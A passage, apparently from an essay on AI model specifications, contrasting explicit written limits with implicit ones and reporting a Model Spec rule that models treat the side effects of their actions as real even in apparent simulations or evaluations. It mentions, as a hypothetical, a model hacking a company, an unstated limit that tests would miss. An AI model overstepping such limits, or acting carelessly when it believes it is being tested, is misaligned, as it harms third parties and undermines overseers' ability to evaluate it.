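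The two cases also differ in whether the limit depends on someone writing it down. A word limit exists only because the shop stated it, but few people would think to tell a model not to hack a particular company. Breaking a limit that was never in the prompt is a failure to respect an implicit intention. Tests of explicit constraints would not detect that failure, because they only check whether a model respects the limits that people remembered to write.

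OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec adds a rule requiring models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Thezvi objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new spec.
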